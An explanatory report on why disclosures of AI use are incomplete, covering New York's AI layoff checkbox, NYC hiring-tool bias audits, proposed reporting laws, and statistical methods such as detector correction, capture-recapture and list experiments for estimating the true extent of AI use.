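The Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act requires large US employers to give notice before mass layoffs, and some states have added their own versions. New York employers with 50 or more full-time employees generally have to file a notice when they plan to lay off at least 25, according to SHRM's *NY Proposes AI Layoff Disclosure Rule Under WARN Act*. The notice is due 90 days before the layoffs.

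In March 2025, on Governor Kathy Hochul's orders, the state's Department of Labor added a checkbox to its layoff notice form. According to the National Law Review, employers should tick it if "technological innovation or automation" contributed to the layoffs, and name the technology. Hochul said the answers would provide data on how technology affects workers. Littler, an employment law firm, pointed out that her proposal gave no guidance on how employers should present the information.

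A little over a year later, more than 160 companies had filed notices and none had ticked the box. In December 2026, *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026) still reported no notices citing AI, although its count may cover only the first year.

Chance is an unlikely explanation. If each company had a 5% probability of ticking the box, the probability that all 160 would leave it empty is

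0.95¹⁶⁰ ≈ 0.0003

or about one in 3,700. So hardly any of these employers were inclined to tick it. But the figure doesn't show whether AI had no part in their layoffs or they preferred not to say.

Employers had reasons not to report AI layoffs. They gain nothing by ticking the AI box on the form, and it is hard to prove that a box left blank should have been ticked. Sarah Rodehorst, who runs a company that makes software for handling layoffs, told Bloomberg that blaming AI on the form carries "real reputational risk", as quoted in Onwards HR's *New York State Updates WARN Notices to Identify Layoffs Tied to AI* (2025). As SHRM described the original proposal, employers whose layoffs were due to AI would also have had to give the affected workers access to training.

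The form also has the same flaw as the Linux kernel's tag, because an empty box can mean "no" or a skipped question. The reasons employers give can be just as uninformative. Money Tracker Daily's *Weil, Gotshal & Manges Layoffs in New York* (2026), which republishes the state's data, lists "Other" as the law firm's reason for a closure affecting 731 workers.

Employers don't have to report every job loss on the form. In July 2026, a nurses' union blamed AI for the layoffs of 12 nurses at a hospital in the Bronx, according to TechSpot's *New York hospital replaces 12 nurses with AI* (2026). Twelve layoffs are too few to require a notice. A company also doesn't have to file one if it stops replacing people who leave, which may be the easiest way to cut jobs that AI can do.

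### What companies say in public

Employers are much more willing to mention AI in public layoff announcements. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that companies hire to help laid-off staff find new jobs, records the job cuts that US employers announce and the reasons they give. In the first 11 months of 2026, employers cited AI for 21% of cuts, or 142,393, up from 54,694 in the same months of 2025.

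The number of job cuts attributed to AI rose 2.6-fold, while AI's share of all cuts rose more than fourfold, from 4.7% to 20.6%. The share rose faster because total cuts fell by 41%, to 692,510, according to Blumenfeld (2026), in *Challenger Report*. Government agencies announced 92% fewer cuts than the year before. A drop in government layoffs raises AI's share even if no company changes its use of AI.

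The monthly figures swing widely. Employers attributed 20,992 cuts to AI in November, more than 16 times as many as in October, according to CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), a Chinese report on the Challenger figures. A few large announcements can account for a jump like this, so employers probably did not start replacing people with AI 16 times as fast within a month. In November, for example, Procter & Gamble said it would reduce its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030, partly through automation. A count of announcements puts a plan like that in one month, though the jobs may disappear over several years.

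Companies may also have reason to exaggerate AI's role in layoffs, since investors will like a gain in efficiency better than falling sales or past overhiring. Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) argues that labour data do not support the number of cuts that employers blame on AI. CFi.CN notes that several studies have found no mass unemployment from AI so far, although large companies that adopt it lay off a relatively high share of staff.

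The formula for the disclosure rate shows how little Challenger's 21% can settle. Here p is the share of cuts that AI really caused, r is the proportion of those that employers attribute to AI, and f is the proportion of other cuts that employers wrongly attribute to it. If p is 10%, r is 75% and f is 15%, the reported share is

0.10 × 0.75 + 0.90 × 0.15 = 21%

If p is 30%, r is 65% and f is 2%, the reported share is again about 21%, so AI could have caused 10% or 30% of the cuts. On the New York form, employers attributed none of their cuts to AI. Either value of p would produce that result if r and f were zero.

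Challenger counts jobs across the country, while the New York figure counts companies that filed notices. The comparison would be much stronger if a researcher checked the forms of companies that had publicly blamed AI for layoffs in New York.

### Bills that ask for more

New York's legislature has tried to get fuller answers. In June 2026 it passed the AI Labor Information Act, by 38 votes to 22 in the Senate and 105 to 35 in the Assembly. Publicly traded companies and businesses with more than 50 employees would report every year to the Department of Labor. According to New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026), they would have to give:

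- the number of employees displaced because of AI
- the hours cut because of AI
- the jobs and hours added because of AI
- the positions left unfilled because of AI
- what they use AI for, and how people oversee it

The department would publish totals by industry, region and size of business. Hochul had not signed the bill by late August.

These reports would cover hiring freezes and new jobs, which the layoff notices omit, and employers that laid nobody off, which would give economists a comparison group. But employers would still have to judge what AI caused for most of the items. Senator George Borrello, who voted against the bill, asked "how do we really know AI is impacting it?", according to The Post-Journal's *Legislature passes AI reporting requirement* (2026). He wasn't sure whether using ChatGPT for advertising instead of hiring someone would count.

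His objection applies even to employers who want to answer honestly. Suppose a call centre has 100 staff. Calls fall by 10%, and a new chatbot then handles a fifth of the remaining calls. The centre now needs 72 people and lays off 28. Without the chatbot it would have laid off 10, so AI accounts for 18 of the job losses. But if calls had not fallen, the chatbot would have eliminated 20 jobs. A manager could defend either number, or report all 28 because the company did not lay anyone off until the chatbot was ready.

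Borrello also objected to the fine of $500 a day for companies that don't report, and suggested that the department run a survey instead. A fine would get more companies to report, but it wouldn't make the numbers more accurate. A confidential survey might, because companies would have less to fear from their answers.

California has so far gone further than New York. Its Senate Bill 951, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2026, applies from July 2027 and requires the state to publish a quarterly summary of job losses due to technology. Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)* explains that employers must make extra disclosures when AI or other automated technology causes a mass layoff, relocation or termination. An employer that decides AI was not the cause therefore has nothing extra to disclose, and its notice will look the same as one from an employer that never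 considered the question. Connecticut's AI law, in force since October 2026, also addresses AI in layoff notices.

There is no federal requirement yet. In 2025 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, introduced the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act. It would require companies and federal agencies to report AI-related layoffs to the US Department of Labor, which would publish the results. Two Democrats and a Republican introduced a version in the House in June 2026. The bill had not become law by early December, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it if it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027.

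A national rule would remove differences between states, but it would still be difficult to decide what counts as "AI-related". Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer quoted by Giella, said of New York's form that without clear guidance "a checkbox is only going to be a checkbox".

### Bias audits of hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144 covers employers' use of automated hiring tools, which should be easier to establish than whether AI caused a layoff. Since July 2023, employers that use certain automated tools to screen applicants or candidates for promotion have had to get an independent audit every year and post a summary online. They must also tell candidates that they use the tool.

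The audit compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes, races and ethnicities. A group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If a tool passes 50% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.6. Under a rule of thumb in federal employment law, a ratio below 0.8 suggests possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a very low ratio and still comply.

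In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) checked what employers had posted in the law's first months. They drew a random sample of 391 employers from a list made up mostly of companies that hire Cornell graduates. In October and November 2023, 155 students searched the employers' websites and job listings, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. They found 18 audit reports (5%) and 13 notices to candidates (3%). Among the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City, they found 14 reports and 12 notices.

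Wright and colleagues could not say how many employers had broken the law, though these numbers make it look as if many had. An employer might have posted nothing because it had no such tool, had never heard of the law, was still looking for an auditor, or was hiding a bad result. It might also have sent notices by email, or put the audit where the students didn't find it.

Above all, the employer might have decided that the law did not cover its tool. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including a person's. For example, a company that gives a CV-scoring program half the weight in its decision and the interview a third must publish an audit, but a company that uses the same program with those weights reversed need not. Only the companies know which weights they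 use, and a recruiter may not assign weights at all.

When the researchers wrote to the employers, 26 replied, and 23 of those said the law did not apply to them. Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance", meaning that outsiders cannot tell an employer that broke the rule from one that was exempt. The compliance rate is

employers with an audit / employers that the law covers

and only the numerator is known. If the law covered all 267 employers with jobs in the city, 5% complied. If it covered 107 of them, 13% did. If it covered only the 14 that posted an audit, every one of them complied.

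The number of covered employers that posted audits is also uncertain, because some employers may have posted one without being required to. One posted an audit along with a statement that its tool was not covered. False AI disclosures in journals create a similar problem.

The published audits probably also make hiring tools look fairer than they are, since the worst results may go unpublished, as with trial results. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the reports were below 0.8. In a companion study, auditors said that many tools on the market fall below that level, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then chosen not to publish it. Withholding an audit can make financial sense because the city's fines for one continuing violation, at $1,500 a day, come to at most $547,500 a year, while a low published ratio could help someone bring a much larger discrimination case.

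One employer told the researchers that it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York City to comply with the law. A count of published audits can't distinguish that employer from one that still uses a tool without disclosing it.

### The city's own checks

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) could find out more than students with a web browser, but it mostly waited for complaints. The New York State Comptroller audited its enforcement for July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings. When auditors rang the city's 311 helpline to ask about hiring tools, 75% of their calls never reached the department, so a low number of complaints would have been weak evidence of how employers behaved.

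The department had also reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same material. The department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. Anyone can read these documents, but the number of violations found depended heavily on who reviewed them.

The department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including interviews with employers and, where appropriate, demonstrations of their tools. These would help more than searching more websites, because an inspector who watches a recruiter use a tool can judge whether the law covers it. Enforcement may also become more active. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has a new commissioner, more staff and a new research division. If more audits appear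 in 2027, it may be because employers fear inspections, not because more of them use hiring software.

The city has a similar problem with its own AI. According to City & State (2026), it relies on its agencies to report the tools they use. A city spokesperson said the March 2026 report listed a record number of tools, which may mean that agencies are using more of them or reporting them more fully.

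### Asking about use instead of cause

The two rules fail for different reasons. Anyone can see which employers had to file the layoff form, but on it employers must judge whether AI caused the layoffs, which they find awkward and outsiders can't check. Whether an employer uses a hiring tool is a matter of fact, but under Local Law 144 the employer's duty to disclose it also depends on a judgment about how much the tool influences decisions.

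New York could improve its layoff form by asking every filer whether, in the past year, it had started using AI for tasks that the affected workers did. Employers would answer "yes", "no" or "don't know" and list any such tasks. An inspector could check the answer against software contracts and staff accounts. Employers would have less reason to avoid answering "yes", because it would not be an admission that AI caused any layoffs. Economists could then look for a link between AI use and layoffs, if they also had answers from employers that laid no one off.

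Employers could still answer dishonestly, and if almost every company answered "yes", the question would soon lose its value and should then ask how much of the work AI does. Employers may also not know whether a program they rent uses AI, so suppliers would have to tell them. Wright and colleagues suggest similar changes to Local Law 144, so that it covers every tool that scores or ranks applicants, however the employer says it uses the result, and the audits are collected in one place.

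Journals that require disclosure only of "substantial" AI use leave authors to decide whether their use counts, as New York's rules do with employers. If a journal instead asked every author whether a model had drafted any of the text, authors would no longer have to judge what is substantial, and those who had used a model for drafting could avoid being counted only by lying.

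## Estimating real AI use and effects from incomplete disclosures

Some people will not disclose their AI use even when a rule requires it. Analysts can still estimate how common AI use is from evidence such as the wording of texts, the overlap between two incomplete lists of AI use, or anonymous surveys. All of these methods require assumptions about the people who did not disclose, and estimating AI's effects requires stronger assumptions than estimating how common its use is.

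### Signs of AI in the text

After ChatGPT's release, words such as "delves" suddenly became more common in biomedical abstracts. In *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2024) used this increase to estimate AI use, much as epidemiologists estimate excess deaths in a pandemic. They projected how often each word would have appeared without AI and attributed the excess to AI.

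Let w be the share of papers that contain a word, and h the share that would have contained it without AI. AI can add the word only to papers that would have lacked it, so the use share is at least

p ≥ (w − h) / (1 − h)

In December 2025, 50% of the abstracts in a large biomedical archive contained the word "these", compared with a projected 33% without AI. If the projection is right, AI helped with at least 0.17 / 0.67, or about 25%, of the abstracts.

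Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, replaced the single word with a set of words so large that nearly every AI-edited paper should contain at least one. This brings the lower bound close to the true share. They estimate that AI helped write 89% of the archive's papers in December 2025, though perhaps only a paragraph of each. For 2024 they estimate 52%, while earlier studies that used the simple gap w − h found 12% to 16%. Combining the old and new figures in one series would therefore show a jump caused by the change in method.

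In simulations, the new estimate was always within two percentage points of the true value, but the simulated human authors never changed their vocabulary. Real authors may have picked up the words AI uses most or begun to avoid them, and the projection gets less reliable with each year after 2022.

Liang et al.'s method, which He and Bu used for journals, estimates a share of text instead of a share of papers. According to *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (2026), the analyst builds one table of word frequencies, P, from human writing and another, Q, from a model's paraphrases of the same texts. The analyst then finds the value of α that makes the observed sentences most probable under the mixture

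(1 − α)P + αQ

The result depends heavily on which model and prompt produced Q. Holzwarth and colleagues note that two teams estimated 18% and 35% for computer science abstracts from early 2024.

Commercial classifiers judge one text at a time, and they now do very well on text that is entirely AI-written. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026), the detector Pangram caught 97% of such texts and flagged none of 9,687 human ones. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon did about as well when simply asked who wrote the text.

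Text that AI has rewritten or edited is harder to detect. In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) had 23 model versions rewrite old scientific abstracts and ran an earlier version of Pangram on the results. Pangram wrongly flagged one of 5,000 human abstracts. It missed 6.5% of the rewrites by GPT-5 but 79.8% of those by Muse-Glimmer, an open-weight model from Meta. Averaged over all the models, it missed 45% of rewrites in the health sciences and 27% in the social sciences, so a comparison of AI use between fields could be wrong even if their authors used the same models.

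Detectors also differ in what they flag as AI text. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) reports that Pangram flagged 64% of lightly edited abstracts and GPTZero flagged 38%.

### Correcting a detector's count

An analyst who knows a detector's error rates can correct the flagged share. Let Se be the detector's sensitivity, the share of AI-assisted items that it flags, and Sp its specificity, the share of other items that it leaves unflagged. The flagged share q is then

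q = p·Se + (1 − p)(1 − Sp)

This is the formula for the disclosure rate with a detector in place of the author: Se replaces the reporting rate, and 1 − Sp replaces the rate of false disclosure. Solving it for p gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which dates from 1978 and which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives in the same way:

p = (q + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

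If a detector flags 15% of a journal's abstracts, and we assume a specificity of 99.98% based on Nakajima and Mizuno's one false alarm in 5,000, the estimate of real AI use depends almost entirely on the sensitivity the analyst assumes.

| How authors used AI | Assumed sensitivity | Estimated use share |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriting by GPT-5 | 93.5% | 16% |
| Light editing | 64.4% | 23% |
| Rewriting by Muse-Glimmer | 20.3% | 74% |

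Disclosures that name the model can help here. If four-fifths of the disclosing authors had used GPT-5 and a fifth Muse-Glimmer, the average sensitivity would be about 79% and the use share 19%. This assumes that authors who hide their AI use choose the same models as authors who disclose it.

The correction also magnifies random error. When the sensitivity is 20%, dividing by Se + Sp − 1 turns an error of one percentage point in q into about five points. The estimate becomes negative if the detector flags a smaller share of items than its assumed false-positive rate, as *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) points out. For example, this would happen if a detector assumed to wrongly flag 10% of human texts flagged only 8% of a journal's papers.

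A detector's specificity is easier to measure than its sensitivity, because analysts can test it on texts from before ChatGPT but have no comparable set of texts that real authors are known to have written with AI. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) checks false alarms on old essays this way but gives no estimate of its own for misses, because nobody knows which applicants used AI.

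Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, applied a more elaborate version of the correction to 5.1 million web pages. They used pages from before 2022 to estimate false alarms and benchmark texts to estimate misses, and let the error rates vary by language and other features. They estimate that 24% of web pages contained AI text in August 2026, with a range of 22.9% to 24.4%. That range is probably too narrow, because it accounts for uncertainty in the measured error rates but not for the possibility that detectors rarely catch text from a new model, which could make the estimate too low.

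### The overlap between two lists

Analysts can estimate AI use with capture–recapture, a method ecologists use to estimate the number of fish in a lake. Ecologists catch some fish, mark them, and see how many of the marked fish turn up in a second catch. Analysts can treat disclosures and detector flags as the two catches, and they don't need to know the detector's sensitivity in advance.

Suppose a journal publishes 1,000 papers. Authors disclose AI use in 90, a detector flags 360, and 60 papers are on both lists. The detector has caught 60 of the 90 disclosed papers, or two-thirds. If it also catches two-thirds of the undisclosed ones, the 360 flagged papers are two-thirds of all AI-assisted papers, so the total is

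N = 90 × 360 / 60 = 540

The two lists together contain 390 of the 540 papers that used AI, so the other 150 were neither disclosed nor detected. The reporting rate is 90 / 540, or about 17%.

The calculation assumes that every paper on either list used AI, and that the detector is equally likely to flag an AI-assisted paper whether or not its authors disclosed the use. The second assumption is probably false. Suppose AI wrote most of the text of 300 papers. The detector flags 90% of them, and the authors disclose AI use in 20%. In another 450 papers, the authors used AI lightly, so the detector flags only 20% and the authors disclose AI use in one in 15.

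| | Papers | Flagged | Disclosed | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy use | 300 | 270 | 60 | 54 |
| Light use | 450 | 90 | 30 | 6 |
| Total | 750 | 360 | 90 | 60 |

The journal would see the same three numbers as before and again estimate 540, but the true total is 750. Authors who hide their AI use may also rewrite the text to avoid detection, which would make the estimate too low in the same way.

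Capture–recapture can also overestimate AI use. Fourie (2026), in *AI and the research assistant*, examined 13,713 economics working papers, which are drafts that economists circulate before journal publication. He found AI disclosures in 992, a detector flagged 1,139, and 137 were on both lists. From these counts, capture–recapture would put AI use at about 8,250 papers, or 60%. But about four-fifths of the disclosures mentioned coding, data work or other research tasks, which leave no trace in the prose. The overlap is small partly because the two lists record different activities, which inflates the estimate.

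An analyst can't detect these problems from the calculation itself. In *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, Theodoro (2026) tested the method on AI agents' activity logs, where the true number of actions was known. When the logs lost slightly more of the actions that one of the records couldn't show, the method's 95% confidence intervals contained the true number only 19% of the time, and the intervals were hardly wider than before.

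A third source of a different kind may help. In Theodoro's live test, the interval calculated from two logs and a record of the system's final state contained the true number in 269 of 277 runs, compared with ten when it was calculated from the two logs alone. For research papers, the third source would have to be something other than the authors' statements or the papers' wording, such as a random audit.

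### Surveys and usage data

Researchers can also ask people anonymously, but Yier Ling, Alex Kale and Alex Imas of the University of Chicago found that students may still not answer truthfully. In their survey of 338 undergraduates, 60% said they used AI, but 90% thought the average student did, according to The Hechinger Report. Students may be under-reporting their own use, overestimating other people's, or both.

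A list experiment hides each person's answer from the researcher. People in one group see three harmless statements and say how many are true of them, but not which. Another group does the same with a fourth statement added, "I have used AI to help with a study". If the groups' averages are 1.20 and 1.34, about 14% of people have used AI this way.

In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) used both a direct question and a list experiment with 2,500 people who take part in paid online studies. When asked directly, 11.3% said they had used AI to help with a study. The list experiment gave an estimate of 14.2%, and the difference could be due to chance. The list experiment's uncertainty interval was about 1.6 times as wide, even though it had four times as many participants.

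They also obtained ChatGPT histories from 408 people who used it at least weekly and matched the chats to the studies these people had completed. In this group, 68.4% had used ChatGPT for a study. About 63% of the people surveyed used ChatGPT weekly, so if 68.4% of those had used it for a study and nobody else had, the overall figure would be 43%, three times the list experiment's estimate. People who donate their histories may differ from those who don't, but the gap suggests that anonymity doesn't solve the problem of underreporting. Respondents may forget that they used AI, or may not think a quick question to a chatbot counts.

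These people had used ChatGPT for only 1% of their 712,930 submissions, and 5% of the people accounted for 64% of those submissions made with ChatGPT. As with the surveys of journal authors, the share of people who use AI can be much higher than the share of items made with it.

AI companies' usage statistics don't rely on anyone's memory, but each company has data only on its own service. In Sehgal and colleagues' study, 76.5% of the people who donated ChatGPT histories also used another AI service more than once a month. Even with the full chat, the researchers couldn't confirm that people had put ChatGPT's answer into their submission.

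### Why effects are harder to estimate

Suppose a software project accepts 1,000 commits, 400 of them AI-assisted. Careful developers made 300 of these, and 3% are defective. Careless developers made the other 100, and 11% are defective. Together, that makes 20 defective commits, or 5%. The 600 unassisted commits also have a defect rate of 5%. Suppose the AI-assisted commits would have had the same rate without AI, so AI has no effect on the defect rate.

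Suppose careful developers disclose AI use in 40% of their AI-assisted commits and careless ones in 10%. Of the 130 disclosed commits, about 4.7 are defective, a rate of 3.6%, compared with 5.2% for all other commits. AI seems to cut defects by almost a third, but only because careful developers are more likely to disclose it.

An accurate estimate of the share of commits that used AI makes this bias worse. Suppose an analyst learns from an audit that 400 commits were AI-assisted, but not which ones, and assumes that the 270 undisclosed ones have the same 3.6% defect rate as the disclosed ones. Subtracting those 270 commits and their assumed defects from the 870 commits without disclosures leaves 600 unassisted commits with an apparent defect rate of 5.9%, so the false benefit grows from 1.6 percentage points to 2.3. To remove the bias, the analyst needs to know which of the 870 commits were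 AI-assisted, at least in a random sample.

Fourie tried to deal with this by comparing papers by the same economist. Papers that disclosed AI use credited 0.55 more research assistants than the economist's other papers, which credited 0.83 on average. One possible explanation is that some teams acknowledge all the help they get, from both AI and assistants. But papers that disclosed AI help only with the writing credited no extra assistants, which counts against this. The economists may still have used and disclosed AI mainly on their larger projects, which would have needed more assistants anyway.

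Using a detector instead of disclosures can also bias estimates of AI's effects. Kusumegi and colleagues, in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (2026), used detected AI text in 2.1 million preprints to study researchers' productivity, and dated each researcher's adoption of AI to the first month in which a detector flagged one of their abstracts. Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet (2026), in *Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models*, showed that this rule produces an apparent rise in output even if AI has no effect. If a detector flags each paper with a probability of 20%, it will flag at least one paper in 20% of one-paper months but in 49% of three-paper months. The months before the first flag contain no flagged papers by definition, so they tend to have fewer papers, and output seems to rise afterwards.

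Renault and colleagues then replaced the detector with a search for the words "data", "paper" or "find". Output appeared to rise by about 45% after the first match, compared with about 43% with their version of the detector. AI may still raise output, but this method can't show whether it does. An analyst who dated adoption from a researcher's first disclosure would make the same mistake.

Some effects can be measured without knowing who used AI. Zhao and colleagues, in *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026), counted citations to papers that don't appear to exist and compared the total with the number expected from earlier years. They estimated an excess of 8,140 in one biomedical archive in August 2025. This works because few other things could have caused a sudden rise in invented references. It would work less well for most outcomes, such as defects or retractions, because they have many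 causes.

### When nearly everyone uses AI

A yes-or-no disclosure field also becomes less useful as AI spreads, because the answers vary less between papers. If a share p of papers use AI, the variance is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when half of papers use AI, about 0.10 at 89%, and about 0.01 at 99%. When every paper uses AI, there are no non-users to compare with.

Precision suffers well before that. If σ is the standard deviation of the outcome, the standard error of the difference between users and non-users among n papers is

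σ / √(n·p(1 − p))

If 99% of authors use AI, an analyst needs about 25 times as many papers as at 50% to measure the same difference between papers written with and without AI equally well. The remaining 1% are also likely to be unusual authors, so the comparison would be poor even with enough papers.

More detailed records postpone the problem. Holzwarth and colleagues compared passages of about 255 words from different sections of the papers. In December 2025, 68% of passages from discussion sections and 32% of those from methods sections showed signs of AI use. A yes-or-no measure of AI use therefore has a variance of 0.22 in each type of section, more than twice its variance for whole papers, where the share was 89%. A form could also ask how much of each task AI did. Detectors may eventually help measure degree too, since Desai and colleagues found that frontier models can often judge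 separately whether AI supplied a text's ideas and whether it supplied the wording.

### Designs that would measure more

**A required question with a "none" option** would replace the free text that, according to *Policy-Conditioned AI-Use Detection* (2026), conferences now request only from authors who judge their use to be above a threshold. Answering would take each contributor a few minutes. The main objection is that people can falsely answer "none", and BMJ Group's low disclosure rate suggests that some do.

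Auditors would check a random sample of items, including those with no disclosure, by asking for drafts, chat histories or an interview. Using a detector to guide the sampling can give the same precision with fewer audits. *The AI Disclosure Paradox* (2026) uses this approach for companies' statements about AI. A model sorts the passages into groups, people check a sample from each group, and the estimate is calculated from their checks.

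Suppose a detector flags 360 of 1,000 papers, and auditors examine 50 flagged papers and 50 others. They find AI use in 45 of the first group and 10 of the second. The use share is

0.36 × 0.90 + 0.64 × 0.20 ≈ 45%

with a margin of error of about eight percentage points. This doesn't depend on the detector's published error rates or on any link between disclosure and detection. At three hours each, the 100 audits would take 300 hours. Intrusion is the main objection, and some authors will have deleted their chats or will refuse to share them. Punishment would make this worse. The NeurIPS conference used Pangram to screen one track in 2026 and rejected 178 papers, 18.4% of the submissions, without review. Authors who expect that from an audit have every reason to hide the evidence, so a statistical audit should not affect decisions about the paper.

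A national statistics office could collect the answers, publish only totals, and keep individual answers from editors, employers and regulators. People would then risk much less by answering honestly. This would cost more than adding a question to a form, because the office would need legal authority and a way to link answers to papers or commits, whose contributors often live in several countries. The main objection is that reviewers would not be told about AI use unless journals kept their own disclosure rules, and authors might then give the journal and the office the same cautious answer.

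**Automatic logging.** Tools could record AI use automatically, so that nobody has to remember or disclose it. NeurIPS already limits reviewers' AI use to a model it has approved and to papers where AI is allowed. *Policy-Conditioned AI-Use Detection* argues that this creates a log without monitoring reviewers' own computers. The organisers would have to pay for the model and protect the logs. The main objection is surveillance, although the system could record only the time, the model and the type of task. Logs would still miss anyone who used another chatbot, and Theodoro's tests show that ordinary logging systems lose records even when nobody is trying to hide anything.
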